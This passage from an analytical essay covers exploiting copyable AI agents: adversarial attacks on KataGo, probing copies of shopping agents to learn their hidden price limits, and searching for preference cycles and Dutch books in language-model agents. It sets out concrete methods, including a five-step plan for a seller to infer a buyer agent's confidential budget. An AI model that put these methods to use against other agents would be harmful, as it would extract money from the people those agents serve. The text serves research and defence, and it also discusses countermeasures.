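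In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later KataGo networks and tested two defences of their own. The first alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The 27% result in the table comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The last column again assumes a $1 bet per game and alternating colours.

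| Victim | Adversary | Positions per move | Adversary's wins | Winnings per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original loop attack | 4,096 | 97% | $0.95 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original loop attack | No search | 6% | −$0.88 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% | −$0.06 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% | $0.30 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same | 65,536 | 27% | −$0.46 |
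| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | $0.82 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% | $0.12 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | −$0.16 |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained | 512 | 81% | $0.62 |
| After nine rounds | The same | 4,096 | 4% | −$0.92 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% | $0.56 |

The repairs reduced the losses. Where the adversary wins less than half its games, it earns less than the value of the game, so by the formula it hasn't shown any exploitability at that setting, though a longer search might still find some. The retrained adversaries also became more specialised. The one that won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network won only 56% against the 2022 network, which the original adversary had beaten 97% of the time.

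However, none of the repairs made the program safe from a new search for weaknesses. The gift attack doesn't use loops. It leads KataGo to give away two stones for nothing when the rule against repeating a position stops it from recapturing. Most of the other successful attacks were new versions of the loop, with a different shape or different stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but training on one version protected the network only weakly against the next. The developers were correcting particular misjudgements, not making the whole policy minimax.

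Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences against them. But a newly trained adversary won 81% of games against the final victim when the victim examined 512 positions per move, and training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing used to train the victim.

The May 2024 network appears to be the latest KataGo that anyone has publicly tested against a newly trained adversary. KataGo has since moved to transformers. According to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, the new network is significantly stronger and makes fewer misreads in complicated fights, but this describes its ordinary play, not its play against a trained adversary. The 78% loss rate of Tseng and colleagues' transformer rules out the convolutional design as the sole cause of the weakness. However, their transformer was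 smaller and weaker than KataGo's, so the result doesn't show how the new network would do.

Work on other games has reduced the computation needed to search for weaknesses and extended the search to more kinds of games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a game-playing policy errs and does not require training an adversary. In games that are not zero-sum, an adversary rewarded for hurting its partner may sabotage the game for both, so *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) restricts adversaries to play that would be rational for a self-interested player. These adversaries still found weaknesses in fixed policies, and training against them made new policies more robust.

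How exploitable a victim is also depends on how it was trained. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained exploiters against several frozen policies and found that a policy trained as a single player was easier to exploit than almost all of the policies trained against opponents. The less exploitable policies included some from league training, in which an agent faces a varied pool of rivals, whereas KataGo trained mostly against itself.

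### Why strength didn't protect KataGo

A program's playing strength is its average result against the opponents it usually meets, while its exploitability depends on its result against the opponent that does best against it. Suppose a program plays perfectly except in one kind of position, which comes up once in 100,000 ordinary games. Fixing the flaw would raise its win rate by at most a thousandth of a percentage point, so its developers would have little reason to notice it and training would do little to correct it. But an adversary that can steer the game into that position would win nearly every time.

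Self-play removes the weaknesses that a program runs into while playing itself. KataGo seldom runs into loops this way, because they are rare in normal games and a version that misjudges their danger is also unlikely to build them to attack. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a policy that nobody can exploit, but in practice training can settle on one that beats all similar policies and can still be exploited.

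The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the adversary. It ranked as a novice over more than 2,300 games on a public server. This cycle is a counterexample to some researchers' argument that games like Go become less like rock-paper-scissors as players improve, so that among strong players the stronger one wins.

Looking further ahead protects KataGo only partly. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had just made its losing move after examining 1,600 options, and in eight of them it found a winning move when allowed to examine 500,000. But adversaries that trained against deeper search learned to set traps in which the decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture instead of six. In five positions from games against a version that examined a million options, KataGo still chose a losing move after examining a billion.

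### What the frozen victim contributed

Because KataGo was frozen, the adversary could train against an unchanging opponent for a million games and then keep winning with the same strategy. A human professional who lost a large looped group would presumably watch for loops in the next game, whereas KataGo did not adapt and lost 973 of 1,000 games.

In the nine rounds of attack and defence, the results depended heavily on which side had trained last. Each new victim soon beat the previous adversary in more than 95% of games when the victim searched 256 positions per move. In most rounds the next adversary then beat the new victim, at least when the victim searched little. An adversary that can copy the current version can always train last. If it can copy only an old version, it has to rely on its attack transferring to the current one, which can fail badly, as the drop from 97% to 6% shows.

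Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the victim while an attacker is still looking for an exploit. To protect a copyable agent, these updates would have to come faster than the adversary can repeat its search, or be kept out of the copies it can obtain. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults. An agent that keeps learning to stay ahead of adversaries hasn't been fully tested in its current form.

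## Finding out the most a buying agent will pay

A buying agent has no equivalent of the minimax policy. Even if the agent is consistent and well informed, a seller who learns its reservation price can take all of its potential gain from the trade.

Suppose that every copy of a shopping agent has the same limit, a whole number of dollars from $1 to $128, and accepts any price up to it. The seller asks one copy to pay $65. If the copy accepts, the limit is between $65 and $128, and if it refuses, the limit is between $1 and $64, so 64 possibilities remain either way. Each further question, put to a fresh copy, halves that number, so the seller can find the limit with seven questions in total. If the limit could include cents, 14 questions would be enough to find it exactly.

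Real copies sometimes answer inconsistently. If each copy gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the seller can ask nine copies each question and take the majority answer. For seven questions, this takes 63 queries, costs about 22 cents at $0.0035 each, and finds the limit more than 99% of the time. Copies are probably less consistent when the price is close to the limit, which would put the result off by a few dollars.

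The seller couldn't search this way in a live negotiation, because an agent that accepts $65 has bought the headphones for $65. Only refusals leave the sale open, so a live seller has to start high and come down, and the agent may leave at any point. Starting high still works fairly well. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful model opened aggressively and then conceded enough to close, which won it the largest share of the gains and the most deals. Buyers that conceded quickly kept the smallest share of the gains.

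Live probing also costs little where prices change constantly. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) models a seller who learns a rival's pricing program by trying each price level for one period. The cost of the experiment approaches zero as the periods get shorter. A seller can't test a series of prices this way on a shopper who buys headphones only once.

### What the limit is worth to a seller

A buyer's surplus is the amount by which the value of the goods to the buyer exceeds the price. Suppose that buyers' values spread evenly from $0 to $100, that each buyer's limit equals its value, and that the goods cost the seller nothing. A seller who knows only this range and asks a price p sells with probability (100 − p)/100, so its average revenue is

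p × (100 − p)/100.

This is highest at p = $50, where it equals $25. Half the buyers accept at that price. They value the goods at $75 on average, so their average gain is $25, and the average surplus over all buyers is $12.50.

A seller who knows each buyer's value charges that amount, or a cent less. The seller earns $50 on average, and the buyers keep no surplus. Half of the seller's extra $25 is surplus that buyers used to keep, and the other half comes from new sales to buyers with values under $50, who bought nothing before and are no better off now.

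The loss doesn't grow steadily as the seller learns more. Suppose each query reveals which half of the remaining range contains the buyer's value, and the seller then sets the most profitable price for that range.

| Queries per buyer | Seller's average revenue | Buyer's average surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25.00 | $12.50 |
| 1 | $31.25 | $15.63 |
| 2 | $39.06 | $10.16 |
| 3 | $44.14 | $5.66 |
| 7 | $49.61 | $0.39 |

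The first answer makes buyers better off on average, because the seller lowers its price to $25 for those with values under $50 and still charges the others $50. Later answers let the seller raise its price towards each buyer's value, and after seven answers buyers gain almost nothing from the purchase. The amplification is then about $12 per buyer.

Existing personalised pricing seems to fall somewhere in the middle of the table. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra in which prices based on customer data raised expected profit by 19% compared with charging everyone the best single price. Total consumer surplus fell by 23%, although more than 60% of consumers got a lower price.

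All this assumes that the buyer can't buy elsewhere. If another shop sells the same headphones for $130, an agent that checks will refuse to pay $159 even with a budget of $160. Its reservation price with the first seller is then $130, and knowing its budget doesn't help that seller. Searching for limits is most profitable when the goods are hard to compare or have only one supplier. A seller can also push the agent towards its limit by lying about scarcity or rival offers, but that is manipulation rather than probing.

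### Patient buyers and forgetful copies

A buyer that deals with the same seller many times can protect itself by refusing prices it would be willing to pay. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this problem in online advertising. Often only one advertiser bids for a space on a web page, so the seller in effect sets a price that the advertiser accepts or refuses, perhaps thousands of times a day.

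Suppose each space is worth $100 to the advertiser, and the seller starts at $100 and cuts its price by 10% after every refusal. A truthful buyer, which accepts any price up to its value, pays $100 in each of 100 rounds and gains nothing. A buyer that refuses the first 21 offers brings the price down to $10.94 and then buys 79 times. It gains $7,036, and the seller earns $864 instead of $10,000.

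Refusing pays only if the buyer cares enough about later rounds. Amin and colleagues multiply the buyer's gain in round t by a weight γₜ, which is at most 1 and never rises. They call the sum of the weights the buyer's horizon:

T_γ = γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_T.

The seller's regret is the revenue it loses compared with charging a truthful buyer the best fixed price. Amin and colleagues prove that, for any pricing algorithm the seller announces in advance, there is some distribution of buyer values for which

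regret ≥ T_γ / 12,

with values and prices on a scale from 0 to 1. If values go up to $100 and the buyer cares equally about 100 rounds, the horizon is 100 and the seller loses at least $833 in the worst case. If each round matters 10% less to the buyer than the one before, the horizon is about 10 and this minimum falls to $83.

Sellers do much better against buyers with short horizons. One of the algorithms in the paper also cuts the price after each refusal, but by a smaller percentage when there are more rounds. Against a buyer with a value of $100 and a horizon of 10, the algorithm's regret over a million rounds averages at most about $4 a round, so the seller collects an average of at least about $96 a round.

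A patient buyer refuses good offers only when its answers affect the prices it will see later. If the seller chose its prices at random, the buyer would have no reason to lie, and the seller would soon have a good estimate of the most the buyer will pay.

Offline probing breaks this link between answers and later prices, because the copies give the answers and the deployed agent pays the price. A copy in a fresh session, with one purchase to make, has a horizon of 1. If it refused to pay $90 for something worth $100, it would give up $10 and never get the lower price that its refusal might bring. Amin and colleagues note that earlier pricing models had no strategic buyers because they assumed a new buyer in every round. Copies in fresh sessions act like those new buyers, except that they all have the same limit.

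The agent could regain the patient buyer's bargaining position if all its copies followed one policy, chosen for its effect on their combined purchases. For goods worth $100, the policy might refuse any price above $70, because a copy that accepted $90 would show sellers that they could charge the other copies $90 too. A seller who probed the agent would then find a limit of $70.

An agent that refuses in this way can give up less than the patient advertiser does. The advertiser gave up 21 purchases to bring the price down, but the agent loses nothing by refusing during a rehearsal, and a seller who has rehearsed can start at $70. The agent does lose deals with sellers who haven't probed it and ask for $85, and with sellers whose own costs exceed $70.

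An individual shopper has little reason to bear these losses to get other people better prices, but a company that buys for millions of shoppers might. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difference in existing markets. eBay bidders take part in only a few auctions and act for the short term. Firms that buy advertising space for many clients deal with the same seller billions of times a day, and can gain by bidding in ways that mislead the seller's pricing algorithm.

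### Reading a limit that the copy lacks

Usually a shopping agent's limit is in its user's private instructions, and a seller's copy doesn't have it. Asking the copy for its limit then reveals at most what the model does by default. The seller can still use copies to learn how behaviour varies with the limit:

1. Write instructions for many imaginary shoppers, with limits from $50 to $500.
2. Give each set of instructions to several copies and hold a sales conversation with each.
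3. Train a model to estimate the limit from the conversation.
4. Change the seller's questions and opening price to make the estimates more accurate.
5. Hold one conversation with the real agent, estimate its limit and name a price.

The seller wrote the instructions, so it knows the right answer for every practice conversation. The live conversation can look like ordinary shopping.

In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested whether a conversation contains enough information to estimate the most a buyer will pay. An AI buyer talked to an AI seller about wireless headphones for up to four turns, and a third AI estimated the buyer's maximum from the transcript. All three were Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model from Anthropic. The seller had five products, priced from $49.99 to $399.99.

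In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's instructions included a budget in dollars and a requirement to keep it strictly confidential. In the other half, the instructions described a shopper without giving a number. The descriptions ranged from a graduate student on a very tight budget to a serious audiophile, and the researchers assigned each one a target. Each half had 60 conversations at each of six target levels.

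| Target | Average estimate, described shopper | Average estimate, confidential number |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

When the agent was given a description of the shopper, raising the target by $100 raised the estimate by about $100 (a slope of 1.00), and the average error was $48. When it was given only a confidential number, the slope was 0.21 and the average error was $92. Agents with only a number to hide asked generic questions, so their conversations were much alike. Those with a description shopped in character: the student's agent deliberated over a $40 price difference, while the audiophile's asked about frequency response and didn't object to $399.99. Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence, which means consistency with an assigned character, not maximisation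 of expected utility.

They checked whether obvious clues explained the result. Descriptions rewritten without any financial words still gave a slope of 0.85. In another test, an AI editor removed every mention of the shopper's job, possessions and circumstances from the finished transcripts, and the slope was 0.93. So the way the agent shopped was informative even when it didn't say who it was shopping for.

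The slope of 1.00 shows only that the AI reader put roughly the same price on each description as the researchers did. The described shoppers had no actual limit. The $500 for the audiophile was the researchers' own label, and they didn't test whether the agent would pay $500 and refuse $550. Agreement was also uneven, with three different descriptions of a $300 shopper producing average estimates of $290, $386 and $480.

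The AI reader in the experiment worked from dialogue alone, with no practice conversations to learn from. Alavi and Nozari didn't try calibrating it on copies, but their results suggest that this would help. For the student, the average estimate was $38 too high and the average error was also $38, so nearly every estimate was too high. A seller who had seen the same error on copies could subtract it. When the researchers removed all dollar amounts from the transcripts, the average estimates still ranked the six shoppers correctly but were on the wrong scale, with $1,390 for the audiophile. Practice on copies could supply the right scale. The seller could also raise the price until each practice copy refused, and so learn the agent's real limits instead of relying on labels.

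Calibration would probably help less against a confidential number. The average estimates for budgets of $150 and $200 were identical, and those for $300 and $500 were $11 apart. Individual estimates at the $200 level missed by $31 on average, so a seller could rarely tell the two highest budgets apart from one conversation. A seller trained on copies might notice signs that the untrained reader missed, or ask questions that reveal the difference, but nobody seems to have tested this.

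The closest test of practising before a negotiation used much simpler agents. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) trained prediction models on 2,000 simulated negotiations in which buyers raised their offers by a fixed formula. In new negotiations, the models estimated the buyer's hidden budget to within 5% of the scale about 82% to 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle. The budget was easy to infer because the formula makes the buyer offer its full budget in the last round. It would be harder to infer the budget of a language model that bargains in its own words.

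Adding random noise to the offers cut the accuracy to between 32% and 40%, and a model that adapted to the noise reached only 34%. The noise also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97% to 90%, and negotiations took about 1.4 times as long. Buyers did slightly worse on price, paying 90.8% of their budget instead of 89.0%, although Rani reports this as a slightly better outcome for the agent.

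Developers already train selling agents on simulated customers. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a language-model seller that must infer buyers' hidden budgets through dialogue. The budgets range from 40% to 115% of the list price, but every buyer opens with a bid of about 25% to 30% of that price, so the first bid doesn't reveal the budget. To turn this into offline probing, a seller would replace the simulated customers with copies of the agent it expects to meet.

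### Hiding the limit

Alavi and Nozari argue that instructions can't stop the agent from revealing its limit, because it reveals the limit by doing its job well. Their evidence comes from editing transcripts after the conversations ended. They didn't test telling an agent with a detailed description to shop as if it had none, so their claim goes beyond what they tested.

Confidentiality instructions have worked poorly in other settings. *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents negotiate while holding private information, compared explicit instructions to protect that information with implicit ones. Leakage was only 4.1 percentage points lower with explicit instructions for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 points lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

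Alavi and Nozari propose three changes to how people delegate shopping, none of which they tested:

- An intermediary could turn the user's description into a generic request before the shopping agent sees it. The agent would then know less about what the user wants, but its conversations might be as uninformative as those with a confidential number.
- The agent could present a different shopper in each session. A seller who had practised on copies would then read the false shopper's limit, though the agent might also buy what the false shopper would like.
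- A service could pool many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a person. This would stop sellers from building up a file on someone, but a seller who estimates the limit and names a price in the same conversation doesn't need to know who the buyer is.

A simpler defence is for the buying agent to say less to sellers. An agent that collects posted prices from several shops and compares them itself gives each seller little information, but it also gives up any discount it might have got by haggling.

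### When being observable helps the buyer

A seller's knowledge of how a buyer will behave can also help the buyer, if the seller knows he will refuse a high price. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and a seller who knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At any price above $16,000, he would now gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would refuse. If the seller can see the bet and would rather sell for $16,000 than not sell, the buyer gets the house for $16,000.

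The commitment works only if the seller knows about it. Schelling gives the example of an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time, but the other side must be able to see both what the instructions are and that they are fixed. When the agent is copyable, the seller can check this by testing copies. If 1,000 copies all refuse to pay $60, the seller can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 300 would accept. At $0.0035 a query, the test costs $3.50. It then makes sense for the seller to offer $50, if the copies accept that price and it is profitable.

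Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a subsidy makes the cost of simulating the other player negative, the simulator always does it. The simulated player then in effect moves first, and can choose its policy knowing that the other side will see it and respond. Queries to a copy aren't subsidised, but they are close to free.

How much could a buyer gain by moving first? Suppose that the goods are worth $100 to the buyer and that sellers' costs spread evenly from $0 to $100. If every copy visibly accepts any price up to L and nothing higher, each seller with a cost below L charges L, and the buyer's average gain is

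(100 − L) × L/100.

The buyer gains nothing with L = $100. With L = $50, it gains $25 on average but loses every deal with a seller whose costs are above $50. This is like the earlier example in which the uninformed seller asked $50, except that the buyer now sets the price.

When copies share a policy, making an exception for one seller can also raise the price the buyer pays to others. Schelling observes that a negotiator with many other deals to protect can say "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else". This is almost literally true for a copyable agent, because any seller who probes it can discover an exception the policy makes for another seller.

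But the seller may commit first. If it has already committed to $19,000, Schelling's buyer is better off paying, and if both have committed, there is no sale. A large seller also has a reputation to protect, since a discount for one company's agents would encourage other companies to make their agents just as stubborn.

The agent also has to keep refusing when the seller searches for better pitches. Even if it refuses a plain $60 offer a thousand times, another pitch may reliably get it to pay $60. Once a seller finds such a pitch, the agent's policy of refusing no longer works as a commitment.

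A buyer that keeps its instructions private to hide its limit also prevents the seller from seeing that it is committed to that limit. The seller can run a copy with a made-up instruction never to pay more than $50, but this doesn't prove that the real agent has that instruction. Kovařík and colleagues raise the related concern that the other party might supply fake source code or change its code after sharing it.

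In Xie's model of agents whose spending caps a machine enforces, a technical proof could show what the buyer authorised its agent to do, or that the seller's pricing program followed its declared rule, but not what the goods are worth to the buyer. Suppose the seller promises to leave the buyer 20% of the value, and the buyer's agent insists on 20%. If the seller estimates the value at $150 and the agent estimates $130, the seller asks $120 and the agent refuses to pay more than $104. The sale fails even though both followed the same rule.

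Observability can also prevent deals that would help both sides. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, two people could start a profitable business, and one of them would then put her share in a password-protected account. If her partner can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and declines to start the business, so both would be better off if simulation were difficult. Similarly, a buyer might withhold details that a supplier's sales agent needs to offer the right product, because those details would also reveal how much the buyer can pay.

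## Searching for preference cycles and inconsistent odds

A money pump works only on an inconsistent agent, whereas even a perfectly consistent agent loses money to a seller who knows the most it will pay. To run a money pump, a trader has to find a cycle in the agent's preferences and then get the agent to trade around it, preferably many times. Testing copies of the agent makes the cycle much easier to find but does little to help the trader profit from it.

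### One lap of a money pump

Suppose an AI agent trades collectible cards for its owner. It prefers card A to card B, B to C, and C to A. It would pay up to $3 to swap B for A, $2 to swap C for B, and $4 to swap A for C. A trader who holds B and C charges $1 for each swap.

| Swap | Agent gives | Agent gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | C | $1 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | $2 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | $3 |

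The agent has A again and is $3 poorer. The trader has B and C again and can start the next lap. The trader could earn $9 a lap by charging the most the agent would pay for each swap.

Gustafsson (2022) describes a version in which the first two swaps are free and only the last has a fee. An agent with foresight can avoid paying. Once it holds C, it can predict that swapping C for B would lead it to pay the fee to get A back. It prefers C to A, so it refuses the second swap and keeps C. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues that other versions work even on agents with foresight. Philosophers also dispute whether an agent can be led into a loss if it merely has no preference between some of the cards.

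### Finding a cycle on copies

Fifty cards make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs and 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 triples. If 1% of the triples are cyclic, there are 196 cycles. A trader who checks triples at random has a 63% chance of finding a cycle within a hundred tries and a 95% chance within three hundred. Each triple takes three questions to a copy, so checking a hundred triples costs about $1 at the earlier price of $0.0035 a question.

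Asking about every pair is better value. It costs $4.29 and finds all the cycles, because each answer counts towards 48 triples. If card i beats wᵢ of the other cards, the number of cyclic triples is

19,600 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2,

since every triple without a cycle has exactly one card that beats the other two. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a similar search, which asks a model about every pair of resources, turns the answers into a graph and extracts the cycles. The second part of that test measures how many of the cycles the model keeps and how many it rejects.

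Some apparent cycles will arise by chance. If the agent were indifferent among all the cards and answered at random, a quarter of the triples would look cyclic. To filter out such cycles, the trader can ask about each pair 18 times, nine in each order, and keep only the pairs where at least 15 answers agree. This takes 22,050 questions and costs $77. For at most $14 more, the trader can find the highest fee the agent will accept for every swap in 196 cycles, using seven questions per swap as in the search for a price limit.

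A live search would take hundreds of real offers. The agent holds one card at a time, so the trader could test only swaps from that card, and every accepted offer would change what the agent holds. The owner might also notice a long run of odd offers from one trader. After a private search, the trader can open with the first swap of a cycle it has already tested.

### Collecting the fees

Only the deployed agent can pay the fees, and each lap takes three more trades with it. If the agent refuses each offer with probability r and stops trading after its first refusal, the trader collects on average

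(1 − r)/r

fees. With a 10% chance of refusal, that is nine fees, or $9 in the card example. A higher fee earns more per swap but probably makes refusal more likely.

The agent's budget limits how much the trader can collect. If the owner gives the agent $20 to trade with, the trader can collect at most 20 fees of $1. The thorough search cost about $92, so the trader would need at least five such agents to break even.

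An agent that remembers its trades could stop the pump sooner by refusing to buy back anything it has recently sold. This rule would block the third swap, although the agent's preferences would still be cyclic. An agent that starts each session afresh can't apply the rule unless someone keeps a record of its trades.

The trader can also spread one lap of the cycle over several agents. Suppose three agents with the same preferences work for one company and hold cards A, B and C respectively. The first pays $1 to swap A for C, the second pays $1 to swap B for A, and the third pays $1 to swap C for B. Each has traded only once, so no agent could spot the problem from its memory alone, but the company ends up with the same three cards and $3 less. If the agents worked for three different owners, each owner would have paid $1 for a card that its agent preferred, and no owner would be certain to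 be worse off.

### Cycles in language models

Early evidence suggested that cycles were becoming rare. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on choices between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. Larger models had fewer cycles in random triples of outcomes, and the largest tested had them in under 1% of triples. But 500 outcomes form over 20 million triples, so even a 1% rate would leave about 200,000 cycles.

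Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, which can hide cycles. Suppose that in one order a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. In the other order, it picks A over B, B over C, and A over C, each 90% of the time. The pooled answers favor A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75%, and A over C 65%. They contain no cycle, but a trader who always shows the pairs in the first order will still find one.

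*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that pooling had this effect in practice. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse, with reasoning switched off. Each model compared seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity, with the options in both orders, which made 60 sets of choices across the five models. The majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. But when the researchers averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking.

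The 24 sets that failed don't necessarily conflict with the earlier figure of under 1%. Seven kinds of violation make 35 triples, and a set fails if even one triple is cyclic. If triples were independent, a cycle rate of 1.5% would cause about 40% of the sets to fail. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) likewise found that full consistency becomes harder to maintain as the number of items grows.

The rate also depends on the task. When models judged long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Financial choices were more consistent. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between portfolios with different returns and risks, again without reasoning. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it usually ranked the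 first above the third. After a correction for position, eleven models did so at least 95.7% of the time, and four of those always did. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 85.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

A model's preferences can be inconsistent without forming a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on sets of 50 items. Under its strict measure, a model that picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A model that picks A over C only 60% of the time fails the test, but a trader can't build a money pump from those majority choices. The models still showed significant violations when the wording and order stayed fixed.

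Chawla and colleagues explain much of this as a mixture of consistent rankings. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to use several rankings of US cities by population. Denver is actually 19th, but it was 41st in the main ranking and third in two others, which had a combined weight of 41%.

A mixture of rankings can produce a cycle across sessions even if no single session contains one. Suppose that in each new session the agent ranks three options A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B, with equal probability. A is above B in two of the three rankings, B is above C in two, and C is above A in two. A trader who offers each swap in the cycle in a new session would succeed two times in three, and could repeat a refused offer in another session. If the agent kept one ranking throughout a long session, the trader couldn't complete the cycle within it.

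In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models complied more with the axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, when they reasoned before answering. Wasson's team and Buchanan and Foster tested models that didn't reason first, so their results probably overstate how often a current agent that thinks before trading would trade in a cycle.

The philosophy paper *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any next-word predictor is bound to have intransitive preferences. If so, a trader could always find some cycle, but it might not be worth the search.

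### Choices that flip with the order

A true preference cycle remains when the wording and order of the options stay fixed. Many models are also inconsistent in a simpler way, favouring an option because of its position. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, nine of the 12 models put an average of at least 95% of the probability on one of them.

If an agent favours whichever option is listed first, a trader who controls the layout might need only two offers to exploit that bias. The trader lists "swap A for B and pay a fee" above "keep A". Once the agent has B, the trader lists the reverse swap, also for a fee, above "keep B". The agent ends up with A and has paid two fees.

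Buchanan and Foster argue that the bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical, because the agent gets the same thing either way. A fee would make one option worse, and they didn't test how large a fee the bias could outweigh. Position mattered mainly when the options were nearly equal in value, so the bias could probably outweigh only a small fee.

An option's position can influence a small model's choice even when much more than a fee is at stake. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3-4B $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the first option could meet. The model chose the option that missed the deadline about half the time, depending largely on its position. Leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 95% to 100% of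 cases.

The owner can protect the agent by showing it each offer in both orders and trading only if the two answers agree. This doubles the number of queries and doesn't remove a true cycle.

### What agents state and what they do

A copy's stated preferences may not match its trades. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) measured models' preferences with 15 standard tests. The results did not consistently predict how the models played three games about shared resources, but behaviour in one game helped predict behaviour in the others. A trader should therefore offer the copy actual swaps rather than ask which card it likes better.

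Inconsistency between two kinds of answer can be a weakness. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six models how much a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and what price change would make that person indifferent between two offers. The two sets of answers should be consistent, but the gaps between them were large and persistent.

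Suppose an agent values hotel room X at $300 and room Y at $250, but would pay $80 to exchange Y for X. A trader charges the agent $80 for the exchange, then buys X back for $300 and sells the agent Y for $250. The agent has Y again and has lost $30. This works only if the agent will both buy and sell at its stated values.

Purchases can reveal the same kind of inconsistency. In an example from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), a shopper pays $11 for one basket of goods when a second basket costs $8. At other prices, the shopper pays $9 for the second basket when the first costs $7. The first choice implies that the shopper would trade the second basket plus $3 for the first, and the second choice implies that they would trade the first basket plus $2 for the second. A trader who offered both swaps at the right times could collect $5, or 25% of the $20 spent.

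GPT-3.5, an older language model, did much better than this shopper on a similar test. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which the model divided budgets between two goods. On average, shrinking the budgets by less than 0.3% removed every inconsistency. Andrews notes that there might be more inconsistencies in tests with more goods. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving models expert roles, such as economist, made their choices substantially less consistent.

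### Dutch books

An agent's beliefs can be inconsistent too. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A trader sells the agent both tickets for $1.10, pays out $1 in either case and keeps 10 cents.

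In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem that a forecaster's probabilities for a finite set of events allow no Dutch book (a set of bets on which the forecaster is sure to lose) exactly when they fit some probability distribution. Researchers can therefore score a forecaster by the sure profit its answers would give a bettor, without waiting to see how the events turn out.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) treats the forecasts as the opening prices of an automated bookmaker whose odds move as bets come in. If a is the probability of an event and b the probability of its opposite, the most a trader can be sure of winning is

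−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

dollars, with the bookmaker's subsidy parameter set to $1. For the rain forecasts this is about 1 cent instead of 10, because the odds move against the trader. A check fails if the sure profit is at least 1 cent, so the rain forecasts just fail. Probabilities of 95% and 15% also add up to 110%, but they allow a profit of 3 cents, because this score is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

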